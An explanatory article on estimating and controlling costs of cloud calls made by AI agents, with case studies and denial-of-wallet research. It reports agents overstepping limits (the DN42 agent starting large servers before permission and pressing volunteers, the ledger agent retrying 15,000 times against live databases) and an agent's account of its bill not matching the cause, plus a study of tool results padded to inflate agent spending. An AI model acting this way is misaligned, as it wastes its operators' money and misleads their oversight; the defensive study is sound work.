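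For the two-week test, the fixed charges come to $69.41. At the expected rate of traffic, the server would send about 230 GB, of which AWS would charge for 130 GB, or $11.70, if the whole test falls in one calendar month. The three figures are then:

- Expected cost for two weeks: about $81
- Cost per month if left running: about $187
- Highest cost per month: about $15,000, with no limit found in the account

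The last figure is very unlikely for a test, but it helps the approver see that the $81 depends on a guess about traffic and that nothing in the account enforces it.

### Two kinds of dry run

A dry run normally means trying out a command without carrying it out. AWS and Google both offer one, but only Google's helps with cost. This is the AWS version for a small server:

```text
aws ec2 run-instances \
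  --image-id ami-12345678 \
  --instance-type t3.small \
  --count 1 \
  --dry-run
```

According to AWS, the command always returns an error, which is `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission to create the server and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A caller with the necessary permissions would get the same `DryRunOperation` for a hundred large servers. If an agent tells the approver that the dry run succeeded, the approver learns only that AWS would allow the call.

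Google's dry run is part of BigQuery, a service for running database queries over very large tables. BigQuery's default pricing depends on how much data a query reads, so Google can estimate the quantity before running the query. This command asks for such an estimate:

```text
bq query --use_legacy_sql=false --dry_run \
  'SELECT country, order_date, amount
   FROM `shop.sales.orders`'
```

For a valid query, BigQuery returns the number of bytes the query would process if the table doesn't change before it runs. Multiplying that number by the rate gives the estimated cost.

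A caller can also set the maximum number of bytes that Google may bill for a BigQuery query. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* explains that BigQuery estimates how much data the query will read before running it, and rejects the query without charge if the estimate is above the limit. If the table has grown enough since the dry run to push the query over the limit, the approver pays nothing. A company can set the limit in the tool that gives the agent access to BigQuery, so that the agent cannot leave it out.

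### Example: a database query

Suppose the orders table holds 4 TiB (a TiB is 1,024 GiB), and the three columns in the query take up 800 GiB of that. The dry run returns 858,993,459,200 bytes, which is exactly 800 GiB. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* gives a rate of $6.25 per TiB after the first TiB each month, which is free. Toolradar's *BigQuery Pricing 2026*, a price tracker, last confirmed the rate on 30 October. If the account has already used its free TiB, the query costs:

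800 ÷ 1,024 × $6.25 = $4.88

BigQuery stores each column separately and charges for the columns a query selects. An agent that writes `SELECT *` to get all the columns would read the full 4 TiB and spend $25. Adding `LIMIT 100` to return only a hundred rows would not reduce the price of querying an ordinary table, though an approver could easily mistake it for a cost control. To look at a few rows, the agent can use BigQuery's free preview.

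The agent can then run the query with a limit of 900 GiB:

```text
bq query --use_legacy_sql=false \
  --maximum_bytes_billed=966367641600 \
  'SELECT country, order_date, amount
   FROM `shop.sales.orders`'
```

The approver now has an expected cost of $4.88 and a highest cost of $5.49, which is the price of 900 GiB at $6.25 per TiB. A single run has no monthly cost. If the agent proposes to run the query daily, 30 runs would read about 23.4 TiB and cost $140.23 after the free TiB.

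Without a limit on the query, the highest cost depends on the project's daily quota. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* gives a default of 200 TiB per project per day, which costs up to $1,250 a day, or $37,500 over 30 days. Before Google Cloud introduced this default on 1 September 2025, the daily amount was unlimited. The quota applies to each project separately, so an agent with access to several projects could use more than 200 TiB a day in total. Similarly, the 900 GiB limit applies to each query separately, so it does not stop the agent from running the query again.

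Bytes don't always give the right price, and an estimator should check for these cases:

- BigQuery charges for at least 10 MiB per query and per table. In one of Google's examples, a dry run returns 10,918 bytes, but the minimum charge is for about 960 times as much. A million such queries would cost about six cents according to the dry run and $59.60 in reality.
- For clustered tables, which BigQuery sorts so that it can skip some of the data, the estimate is an upper bound. A limit can therefore block a query that would have cost less than the limit.
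- Some machine-learning operations have a higher rate per TiB. Google also charges separately for running Python functions or using its Earth Engine service within a query.
- Customers with capacity pricing pay for processing units called slots, regardless of how much data a query reads. In the Standard edition, a slot costs $0.04 an hour. BigQuery adds slots in steps of 50 and by default charges for at least a minute, so even a ten-second query can cost 3.3 cents.

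A query can also lead to storage charges that the dry run does not include. If the agent saves all 800 GiB of results in a new table, Google charges about $18 a month to store them at the standard rate, after the first 10 GiB, which are free. That is nearly four times the price of the query. The rate falls by about half if the table goes 90 days without changes, but the charge continues until someone deletes the table. An approver who sees a dry-run figure should therefore also check where the results will go.

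An agent has to check what an expensive query will cost before running it, because stopping the query partway through does not reliably save money. Google warns that a cancelled query may cost as much as a completed one.

### How well agents predict their own token use

Some proposed calls set another AI model to work. For example, an agent may ask to hand a programming task to a second agent, and the approver wants to know how many tokens the second agent will use. A token counter can measure the first prompt exactly, but that count is a poor guide to the total for the whole task.

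The reason is that an agent works in rounds, and in many systems each round sends the full conversation history to the model again. If the first prompt has p tokens, each round adds a tokens to the history, and the task takes n rounds, the total input is:

input tokens = n × p + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A task that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens in each later round uses 1.96 million input tokens over 40 rounds. Before the first call, the token counter would have shown 10,000. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 more than triples the total, to 7.12 million. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the agent still has to guess the number of rounds.

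Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether agents can make that guess. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked on each problem four times, using the same agent software.

Token use varied a lot even when the same model repeated the same problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to thirty times as many. The extra tokens often didn't improve the result. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next group and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

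The difficulty of the problem was not a reliable guide either. Human experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer correlated only modestly with token use (0.32, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An approver who expects a small fix to be cheap may therefore be wrong.

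For the prediction test, the researchers asked each model to estimate its token use before starting. The agent could read the code and run existing tests, but not fix the problem, and it received a worked example of an estimate. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A straight-line relationship with the predictions therefore accounts for only about 15% of the variation in actual use (0.39 squared).

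All eight models also tended to predict too few tokens. The error was worst for input tokens, which made up most of the cost. Without the worked example, most models did not follow the instructions reliably, so the researchers reported results only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Those two models' correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and their underestimates grew. This suggests that the figures in the example did not cause the low predictions.

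Making the prediction also uses tokens. It cost less than 6% as much as doing the task for GPT-5.2, about 32% as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for two older Claude models. For a small job, letting the agent start with a low token limit can be cheaper than asking it for a careful forecast.

The models in the study are no longer the newest, and predictions improved from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next, so current models may do better. Even a perfect estimator would make some errors, because nobody can know in advance whether a particular run will be expensive.

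Bai and colleagues think rough predictions could still help flag expensive tasks for approval before they begin. That seems reasonable for deciding which tasks need a closer look. Records of similar tasks are a better basis for a dollar figure, ideally with the range of past costs as well as the average. If there are no records, the approver can treat the agent's estimate as a minimum and ask for a token limit. Bai and colleagues also point to work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on agents that keep to a budget while using tools.

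The study measured token use in programming, not how well models price cloud resources. An agent can look up a server's hourly rate, but it has to estimate what size of server it needs and how much traffic to expect. Those estimates are closer to what the study tested, since they also depend on how the work will go. In the DN42 case, the job did not need the machines, and an exact price would not have changed that. An approver should therefore ask the agent why it chose a particular size and how much use it expects, and get the prices from a program that reads the provider's list.

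## Checking the estimate against past accidental bills

An estimate can use the right prices and still be too low by a factor of ten or more. The missing money usually comes from something the estimate left out, such as a second copy of every server or a job that nobody stopped. Past accidents show where to look for such omissions. Nobody broke into an account or stole a key in these four:

| Task and calls | Expected cost | Actual cost | When and how it came to light | What an approver could have seen |
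|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent creates servers to scan the DN42 hobby network (2026) | About $5 a month, by members' estimates | $6,531.30 | After about a day, from card charges | Five servers with 48 processors each, and a template already in use |
| An agent corrects a company's ledger with over 15,000 paid calls (2026) | Unknown | About $50,000 | After less than an hour, but it is unclear how | The same call again after an error |
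| Amazon matches author records to products with an AI model (2026) | About $187,500, calculated from the overrun | $1.8 million | After five months, but it is unclear how | The model's name and the number of records |
| DataChef runs an automated workflow on AWS (2021) | Up to $10, judging by its budget | $14,000 | From a budget alert | Which events start the workflow |

These cases are a selected sample, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. People write about ruinous or funny bills, not correct estimates, and they may never notice a small overcharge. Nobody has published the number of calls that agents made without trouble over the same period. Some of the accounts also come from companies that sell controls for agents. The cases still show how a bill grows and how large the error can get.

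### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which volunteers practise running the technology of the real internet. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes how an account named JertLinc3522 contacted the network's administrators on 9 May. The account said it was an AI agent and asked them to register it so that it could index the network. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide. When it replied that it needed permission to write code, they told it to ask its owner, who agreed.

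Later that day the agent submitted a registration request with its plan to scan every address in the block fd00::/8 once an hour. The scan would use five m8g.12xlarge servers with a combined speed of 100 gigabits per second. Most DN42 members have connections of only 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second, so the scan could have overwhelmed them.

The scan was also impossible because the block contains 2^120 addresses. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that quotes Lan Tian's write-up at length, one member calculated that scanning a single subnet of 2^64 addresses at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years. The block contains about 72 quadrillion such subnets. An approver could have found the problem without understanding networks, by dividing the number of addresses by the scanning speed to get the duration.

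The agent had started the servers before the volunteers accepted its registration. While they discussed the plan, it reminded them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Lan Tian reports that the volunteers reached a silent consensus in their chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. They asked it for long calculations and sent it to a website full of generated nonsense. But they had no access to the AWS account, and the agent made all the calls itself.

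The operator stopped the agent after about a day because of the charges on their card. About an hour later, the DN42 mailing list received an email request for donations that gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed the bill on the repeated runs of the template, which had duplicated servers, load balancers and Lambda functions (short programs that AWS runs on demand).

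Everything known about the case comes from Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the original request is behind a login and that the mailing list's public archive does not contain the email. The write-up gives two totals that differ by 20 cents. Nobody knows whether the operator had set a budget alert, so we can't conclude from this case that an alert failed.

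### Repricing the DN42 servers

Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists the largest server in the same family at $8.617 an hour in Northern Virginia in April 2026. According to AWS, that server has 192 virtual processors, four times as many as the m8g.12xlarge. AWS normally prices the sizes in a family in proportion, so an m8g.12xlarge should cost about $2.15 an hour. This gives the following costs for server time, assuming that every server ran for a full 24 hours:

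| Servers | Cost for 24 hours | Share of the $6,531.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one copy of the template) | $258.51 | 4% |
| 30 (six copies) | $1,551.06 | 24% |
| 125 (25 copies) | $6,462.75 | 99% |

An estimate for the first day of one copy would therefore have left out 96% of the bill. The figure of 30 servers comes from a DN42 member who mentioned it when refusing to donate, and it may have been a guess. If it is right, about $4,980 of the bill came from something else.

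To reach the full amount through duplication alone, the agent would have had to apply the template about 25 times at the very start. If it added copies evenly through the day, it would have needed about 50, because each would have run for 12 hours on average. Neither the operator nor Lan Tian is known to have said how many times the agent applied the template.

The region may account for part of the gap. Members of the chat channel guessed that the servers were in Singapore. The small database server in the previous section cost 72% more in Hong Kong than in Northern Virginia. With the same markup, 30 of the DN42 servers would cost about $2,670 a day, still well under half the bill.

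Outgoing traffic could easily account for the rest. Each server had a network speed of 22.5 gigabits per second. At half that speed, a server sends about 5,060 GB an hour, which costs $456 at $0.09 per GB before any volume discount. Five such servers would run up $4,980 in a little over two hours. Lan Tian's write-up has a section on wasting AWS's outgoing traffic, so the volunteers at least considered it. But the operator didn't mention traffic when explaining the bill, and the agent could not have scanned DN42 before the network admitted it. The template runs explain why the cost exceeded $259, but without an itemised bill, the cause of most of the total is unconfirmed.

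The procedure from the previous section would still have worked reasonably well here, even for one copy. The servers would have cost $1,810 for the week until the key expired and $7,863 a month if left running. The monthly figure is higher than the actual bill and more than 1,500 times the $5 that members thought sufficient. It would have been a good reason to refuse the request, although it says nothing about duplication. (The key's expiry would have prevented new calls, but it would not have stopped the servers that were already running.)

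### A ledger correction that repeated 15,000 times

The DN42 agent spent its money on a few large resources, while an accounting agent spent far more in less time on calls that cost a few dollars each. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, takes the case from the news site Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant. Churchill names neither the company nor the API that the agent called.

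A global financial-services company had set up the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and its formatting tool failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It could write directly to the company's billing databases, so it also disrupted live transactions.

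That is at most $3.33 per call on average, and more than four calls a second. An approver who saw a price of $3.33 for correcting a ledger entry would probably have allowed the call. The first calls may have cost even less if the agent's prompts grew with each failed attempt.

The repetition was the sign of trouble. Sending a request again with the same parameters right after an error is unlikely to succeed unless the error was temporary. The host can detect such repeats by comparing each call with the last one, without understanding the task.

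Requiring approval for every call would also have slowed the loop. A person who answers a prompt every ten seconds can allow 360 calls an hour, or about $1,200 at the average price, and would surely become suspicious long before that. But the protection ends once the user approves the tool permanently, which is tempting when an agent uses it all day.

### Amazon's author-matching project

Amazon took five months to notice that a project using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had exceeded its budget. The project was meant to match author records with product listings in Amazon's store. It ran 860% over budget, and the deployment failed. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* (2026) describes the internal figures, which the *Financial Times* first reported.

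An overrun of 860% means the project cost 9.6 times its budget, so the budget was about $187,500. If Amazon spent the money evenly over the five months, the project used up its budget after about 16 days. Billing lag cannot explain a delay of four and a half months. The figures must have been available for most of that time, so either nobody compared them with the budget or nobody acted on the comparison.

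The Next Web blames the bill on an expensive model and a lack of safeguards. Amazon used one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and the cheaper Haiku costs a third as much. With the same number of tokens, Haiku would have cost $600,000, still more than three times the budget. Running the requests in batches, which AWS offers at half price, would have reduced that to $300,000, which is still over budget. The project must therefore also have used more tokens than planned, unless the budget already assumed a further discount. The article mentions retry loops and jobs that process a whole catalogue instead of a sample as typical causes of such bills, but it does not say whether either occurred at Amazon.

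An approver can catch both kinds of error with a trial run. Suppose an agent wants to process 50 million records. It first processes 1,000 randomly chosen ones, which costs $4.50. The estimate for all of them is:

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $4.50 = $225,000

The agent can repeat the trial with a cheaper model for another dollar or two and compare the quality of the results. In Amazon's case, a trial might also have shown that the matching did not work well enough. A trial of 1,000 records can miss rare, very long records, so it makes sense to pause after the first 1% of the full job and compare the cost again.

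Amazon had two smaller overruns, about $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system for speeding up deliveries. The company called the cases isolated and said they do not reflect how its teams work. They involved a few groups in a corporate workforce of roughly 300,000. Until recently, Amazon ranked its staff by AI usage, but it ended the ranking after employees inflated their token counts. When a company rewards high usage, people may not recognize a large token bill as a mistake.

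### Accidents before AI agents

People ran up similar bills without AI agents years earlier. On 1 July 2021, AWS automatically notified the firm DataChef that its account had exceeded a $10 budget and was forecast to reach a total of $23,000. An employee found that Step Functions, an AWS service that runs a series of steps automatically, had run far more than it should have. A Lambda function had also run repeatedly. The final bill was $14,000.

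The alert reached someone who acted on it. But that person could not tell at first which system was responsible, because the workflows had no tags (labels that customers attach to resources to record what they are for). An approver can require every request from an agent to include a tag naming the task. This shortens the time between noticing a charge and knowing what to switch off, though it doesn't reduce the cost.

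In a 2020 case, the cost rose too fast for a billing alarm to help. Last Week in AWS's podcast *Whiteboard Confessional* discusses a customer whose bill rose by 9,000% because of files in a storage bucket that was open to the internet. The whole problem lasted less time than a billing alarm took to detect a rise, which the host, Corey Quinn, said was at least 8 hours and sometimes 24 to 48.

The delay matters more when a job spends money faster. The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, and Amazon's project spent about $490. Their bills differ so much mainly because the agent ran for a day and the project ran for five months. The accounting agent spent at least $50,000 an hour. If the company had learned of the loop only from an alert 12 hours later, the bill could have reached $600,000.

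### A check for each multiplier

Several ordinary mistakes can multiply into a large one. Suppose a job needs one small server for a week, which costs $5. The agent picks a server three sizes larger, and because each size usually costs twice as much as the one below, the price rises eightfold. It applies its template three times. Then somebody removes the servers after four weeks instead of one. The job now costs:

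$5 × 8 × 3 × 4 = $480

An approver can look for each multiplier separately:

| Multiplier | Example | Check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Oversizing | The 48-processor servers for DN42 | Ask what rules out the next smaller size |
| Duplication | The DN42 template | List what already exists for the task |
| Retries and loops | The accounting agent | Multiply the cost of one call by the greatest number of attempts |
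| Recursive triggers | A job whose output starts the same job again | Trace where the output goes |
| Costlier models | Amazon's use of Sonnet | Compare a cheaper model on a sample |
| Forgotten or idle resources | The DN42 servers waiting for admission | Multiply the hourly rate by the hours until someone next checks |

**Oversizing.** An agent can usually give a plausible reason for a large server. The DN42 agent said that powerful machines would finish the scans quickly and so keep them unobtrusive. A better justification is a measurement, such as the memory that the same program used on a smaller machine. Without one, the agent can start with a small server and ask for a larger one if it is too slow.

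**Duplication.** A request to apply a template a second time looks almost the same as the first:

```text
aws cloudformation create-stack \
  --stack-name dn42-scan-2 \
  --template-body file://scan.yaml
```

The only hint is the 2 in the name, which the agent chooses and could just as well leave out. The approver should therefore check the account. This free command lists the running servers with their types and start times:

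```text
aws ec2 describe-instances \
  --filters Name=instance-state-name,Values=running \
  --query 'Reservations[].Instances[].[InstanceId,InstanceType,LaunchTime]' \
  --output table
```

The list covers only one region, so someone has to run the command for every region the agent can use. The agent's own summary can't replace this check. According to Kelly, the DN42 bill had a different cause from the one the agent described. If the new servers are meant to replace old ones, the approver can ask the agent to delete the old ones first.

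An agent can also create duplicates when a request succeeds but the reply gets lost, and the agent tries again. AWS's call for creating servers has a ClientToken parameter to prevent this. If the agent repeats a request with the same token, AWS returns the original servers instead of creating new ones. The agent has to set the token itself, because AWS's command-line tool otherwise generates a new one for each command.

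Several layers of software may retry the same request. If the agent, its tool and the tool's network library each make up to three attempts, one approved action can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The approver should ask for the total, because each developer may know only the limit in their own layer. An agent should also stop and report the problem when it meets an error it cannot resolve, as Churchill also recommends. In the accounting case, this would have left one unformatted record for a person to fix.

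**Recursive triggers.** Cloud services can start a program automatically when something happens, such as the arrival of a new file. This arrangement causes a loop:

```text
trigger:  a new file in the folder "reports"
action:   run the program make-report
output:   a new file in the folder "reports"
```

If a program saves its reports in the folder that triggers it, each report starts the program again, and the loop continues until somebody stops it or the provider detects it. If the program writes two files each time, the number of runs doubles with every round, and after twenty doublings a single round contains more than a million runs. The approver may see only a harmless-looking request to connect a folder to a program. Writing the output to a different folder prevents the loop, as long as no other program copies it back. Testing with a single file and then switching off the trigger shows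 whether the program behaves as planned.

**Costlier models.** Checking for an expensive model is one of the easier checks, because the request usually names the model. It is harder when an agent hands work to other agents, since each may default to the same expensive model. The approver can ask for a separate model choice for each step, because sorting a million short records does not need the same model as designing a database.

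**Forgotten or idle resources.** One copy of the DN42 servers costs $10.77 an hour. If an agent creates it at five on a Friday afternoon and nobody checks until nine on Monday morning, the servers run for 64 hours and cost $689. The DN42 agent also paid for servers that could not be used until other people gave permission. An approver can ask whether everything else the job needs is ready, and postpone the paid step if it is not.

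If a call creates something, the approver should first check how large it is, how many copies there will be and how long it will be until someone removes it. If a call is billed by the request, the number of repetitions matters most, followed by the model and the amount of data. An approver with time for only one question can ask how many times the agent has already made this call or a similar one, and look for the answer in the host's history or the provider's records.

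## Allowing for attackers who run up the bill

An attacker can deliberately run up a company's bill in much the same ways as the accidents in the previous section did, by sending traffic to its website, using a stolen key or giving its agent tool results that keep it busy. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. Because the request that an approver sees usually looks normal, attackers mostly affect the last of the three figures in an estimate, the highest cost.

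### Traffic that the owner pays for

The term "denial of wallet" is a play on denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with requests until it stops responding. An earlier term for attacks on the victim's budget, economic denial of sustainability, dates from 2008. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the newer term for serverless computing, in which the provider runs short programs such as Lambda functions on demand. In their definition, attackers keep triggering these functions in large numbers until the bills exhaust the victim's money. Researchers now also use the term for other usage-priced services, including language models.

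Automatic scaling lets an attacker raise a website owner's bill by sending a flood of requests. If the website runs on one rented server, the flood overloads its processors and visitors get error messages, but the hourly rate stays the same. If the website is serverless, the provider starts more copies of the program as more requests arrive. The site keeps working normally for visitors, and the owner pays for the running time of every copy.

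The owner can limit the number of requests or the running time, but Kelly and colleagues point out that this turns the attack back into denial of service. Once attackers have used up the allowance, real customers can't reach the service either. The owner has to decide in advance whether a large bill or an outage would be worse.

An attacker can run up the bill without sending a flood of requests. Kelly and colleagues describe a "leech", a program that sends requests slowly enough to pass for an ordinary visitor and keeps doing so indefinitely. For example, downloading a 10 MB file once a second for 30 days causes about 25,900 GB of outgoing traffic, which costs the owner about $2,300 at $0.09 per GB. A firewall that learns what normal traffic looks like may not help, because an attacker can increase the rate gradually until the firewall treats the higher level as normal. As a possible motive,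 Kelly and colleagues suggest that a competitor could inflate a start-up's usage until the start-up borrows money to expand, and then stop.

Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote. Four years later, *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) still found real data on financial losses exceptionally scarce. Many victims don't recognise the attack, and those who recognise it have reasons not to disclose it. Only ten studies met the review's criteria. Researchers often have to train and test their detectors on simulated traffic, so their reported accuracy of up to 99% may not hold for a real website.

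Dorsett and colleagues also surveyed security and network professionals in Australia. All of them knew about attacks that flood a site with traffic, but only 13.6% had heard of denial of wallet, and nobody could confirm whether their organisation had ever been a victim. (The published percentages would fit a sample of as few as 22 people.)

One of the better-known cases was an accident. In 2024, a software engineer showed that AWS could charge the owner of a private storage bucket up to $1,300 a day for requests it had rejected. The engineer's bucket happened to have the same name as the default backup location in an open-source program, so copies of that program kept trying to save files there. Anyone who knew a bucket's name could have done the same on purpose. AWS has since stopped charging for rejected requests from outside the customer's organisation.

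Files that anyone may download are still a risk. In the 2020 case from the previous section, files in an open storage bucket raised a bill by 9,000%. The owner pays the same whether the downloads come from a criminal, a badly written crawler or a popular link.

An approver should therefore ask who will be able to trigger charges after the call. If only ten employees can query a database, its highest cost depends on how much those ten might plausibly use it. If the call creates a public web address that starts a function, anyone on the internet can add to the bill.

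### Stolen keys

In February 2026, a thief used a small Mexican software firm's API key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges in 48 hours, generating text and images with Gemini 3 Pro. The firm usually paid $180 a month. These figures come from a Reddit post by one of the firm's three developers, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Nobody has established how the thief got the key, though several Reddit users suspected that it was one of the public keys that Google had made usable with Gemini.

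Another three-person company, an agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, received a $14,000 bill for a single day. According to InfoQ, attackers took long-lived access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, planning to use the cheaper Haiku model and expecting to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting for enabling models individually, so the attackers could use every model.

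Stolen model access is quicker to exploit than stolen server access. A thief who wants to mine cryptocurrency has to start machines, keep the owner from noticing them and wait days for the proceeds. A thief with access to a model can send prompts or sell the access immediately, and the provider supplies the machines. The Gemini thief spent about $1,715 an hour. Spending that much on servers would take about 800 of the 48-processor machines from the DN42 case, all running for the full two days.

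Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an early case in 2024 and estimated that it could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Its researchers found signs of a proxy, a program that passes on requests, that could let other people use the stolen accounts. The thieves also had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, which let them quickly sort a large batch of stolen keys.

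Approval prompts don't stop someone who has stolen a key, because the thief sends requests to the provider without going through the host. An approver can only reduce the damage beforehand, by looking closely at any call that creates a key, stores one on a server or extends what it can do. The agency's chatbot needed only one model. If its keys had been restricted to Haiku, the agency would have paid Haiku's prices for the thieves' requests, and the stolen access would have been worth less to buyers.

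Someone watching the account can spot an attack sooner in a log of API calls than in the bill. InfoQ notes that AWS's log, CloudTrail, records a call within minutes, while the cost appears about a day later.

### Paying repeatedly for one tool result

An attacker can also make an agent waste money without stealing anything. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that has already connected its agent to an outside service, such as a document search. The attacker gains control of the service's results, makes them longer than they need to be, and suggests that there is more to fetch. The tool keeps its name and description, the user asks for the same things as before, and the attacker has no access to the company's keys or computers.

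This costs money because the host usually sends the result to the model again, with the rest of the history, on every later call. The formula from the section on estimating therefore applies. With an opening prompt of P tokens, results of T tokens each and N model calls, the total is:

input tokens = N × P + N(N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

In an ordinary task, T depends on what the agent looks up. In an attack, somebody else chooses it, and that person can also try to increase N. With an opening prompt of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

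| Model calls | Results of 100 tokens | Results of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 39,000 | 210,000 |
| 40 | 118,000 | 820,000 |

At Gemini 4 Argon's price of $4 per million input tokens, the 20-call task costs 16 cents with short results and 84 cents with long ones. If the attacker can also keep the agent going for 40 calls, the task costs $3.28. Providers charge less for text they have cached, so the actual bill may be lower.

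To check that later model calls include earlier results, Zhang and colleagues ran eight short sessions in which GPT-5.5 had to fetch three pages of a document. In one session, they added 400 tokens of padding to the first result only. Each of the next three model calls contained about 400 extra tokens, although the later results had no padding. In another session, they padded every result, and the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user who checked only the answers would not have noticed the padding.

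The main experiment covered 243 runs with six families of models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Zhang and colleagues tried several forms of the attack. Some sent long results from the start, others began with short ones and lengthened them later, and one tried to make the model write long answers, because output tokens usually cost more. They calculated the cost of 78 sessions from list prices (a few of these came from additional models):

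| | Attack sessions | Normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a price | 69 | 9 |
| Average cost | $0.820 | $0.014 |
| Highest cost | $3.404 | $0.025 |

The most expensive attack session cost about 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one. Part of that gap may be due to the normal sessions using a different task. The gap is only $3.40, but the attack matters more for a company whose agent handles thousands of requests a day. At the average costs in the table, a thousand attack sessions would cost $820, compared with $14 for a thousand normal ones.

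A fairer comparison used the same four-step task with and without the attack, on two providers. Two forms of the attack raised the cost by 19% to 31%, while one that started with short results raised it by less than 1% or not at all. After only four calls, the agent has paid for each result just a few times. In the main experiment, too, the sessions with the most calls tended to show the largest increases, and on Llama 3.3 the simplest attack failed because all nine runs ended within two rounds. Limiting the number of calls is therefore one of the better protections.

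### What the 14,293-fold figure measures

The study reports a 14,293-fold increase in input, which Zhang and colleagues calculated by dividing all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens of that session's first call. The figure therefore does not mean that the bill was 14,293 times as high as normal. Any session with more than one call has a ratio above one, even without an attack, and most of the models had medians between 24 and 55 in their normal sessions.

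In the 20-call example, long results bring the total to 210,000 tokens, which is 210 times the first prompt of 1,000. But the normal task already uses 39 times the first prompt, so the attack makes the input only 5.4 times as expensive.

A short first prompt makes this ratio much larger. If the first prompt had only 10 tokens, the same 20 calls with long results would use 190,200 tokens, or 19,020 times the first prompt. The input would cost 76 cents, less than in the original example. An approver who wants to know what an attack could cost should look at the total tokens and their price.

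### Limits in the host

Deleting old results would end the repeated charges, but agents often need those results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on tasks that depend on earlier results, agents completed 2 of 12 tasks with each provider when the host deleted the results. When the host replaced them with short summaries of the facts, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 with the other. A fixed program wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls. In a second set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them, so summaries save money even without an attacker.

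Zhang and colleagues combined this with four limits that the host checks before it sends anything back to the model. These are the medium settings:

| Limit | Medium setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens per round, 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if that is more than 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls per round, 15 calls in total |
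| Spending | $0.10 per session |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, medium and loose versions of the limits, and all three versions stopped every attack. The growth limit usually triggered first. However, a real attacker, unlike a recording, could react to that limit by sending smaller results. In the 20-call example, the input grows by only 1,000 tokens a call, so the growth limit would never trigger and the limit on rounds would have to stop the agent. The researchers also constructed seven attacks knowing the thresholds. One of the other limits caught each attack that stayed below the growth limit, at a cost of at most $0.105.

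In 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two. In a separate test with an MCP connection, the host blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 normal four-step tasks finish.

The growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 normal runs, but the limit of five rounds in a row interrupted all 60 normal workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the five-round rule to also consider how much the input grows, and it no longer interrupted any of the 60. The $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of them. A spending limit that is too low can also waste money. In another test, the $0.10 limit ended nine of 24 tasks when each had completed nine of its ten milestones, so the user had paid for most of the work and got no result.

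A spending limit of this kind also acts one call late, because the host learns the cost of a call only after paying for it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reserving tokens before each model call, enough for the input plus the longest answer the host will allow. If an agent has 8,000 tokens left, and its next call has 6,000 tokens of input and may produce up to 4,000 tokens of output, the host refuses the call because it could use 10,000. When the host allows a call and the answer is short, it returns the unused tokens to the budget. The drawback is that the host sometimes refuses a call that would have stayed within the budget.

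Chen and colleagues also address repeated attempts by giving each part of a task its budget only once. The agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the part. If something goes wrong, it can draw on a separate reserve, which all parts share and nobody can refill. Without these limits, an attacker could get the agent a fresh budget by causing an error whenever the money ran out.

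The method suits routine work better than open-ended research, because the parts of the task have to be defined in advance and the host has to confirm from the company's own records that each one is complete. Its budget also counts only model tokens, so it excludes charges such as the hourly rate for a server the agent starts.

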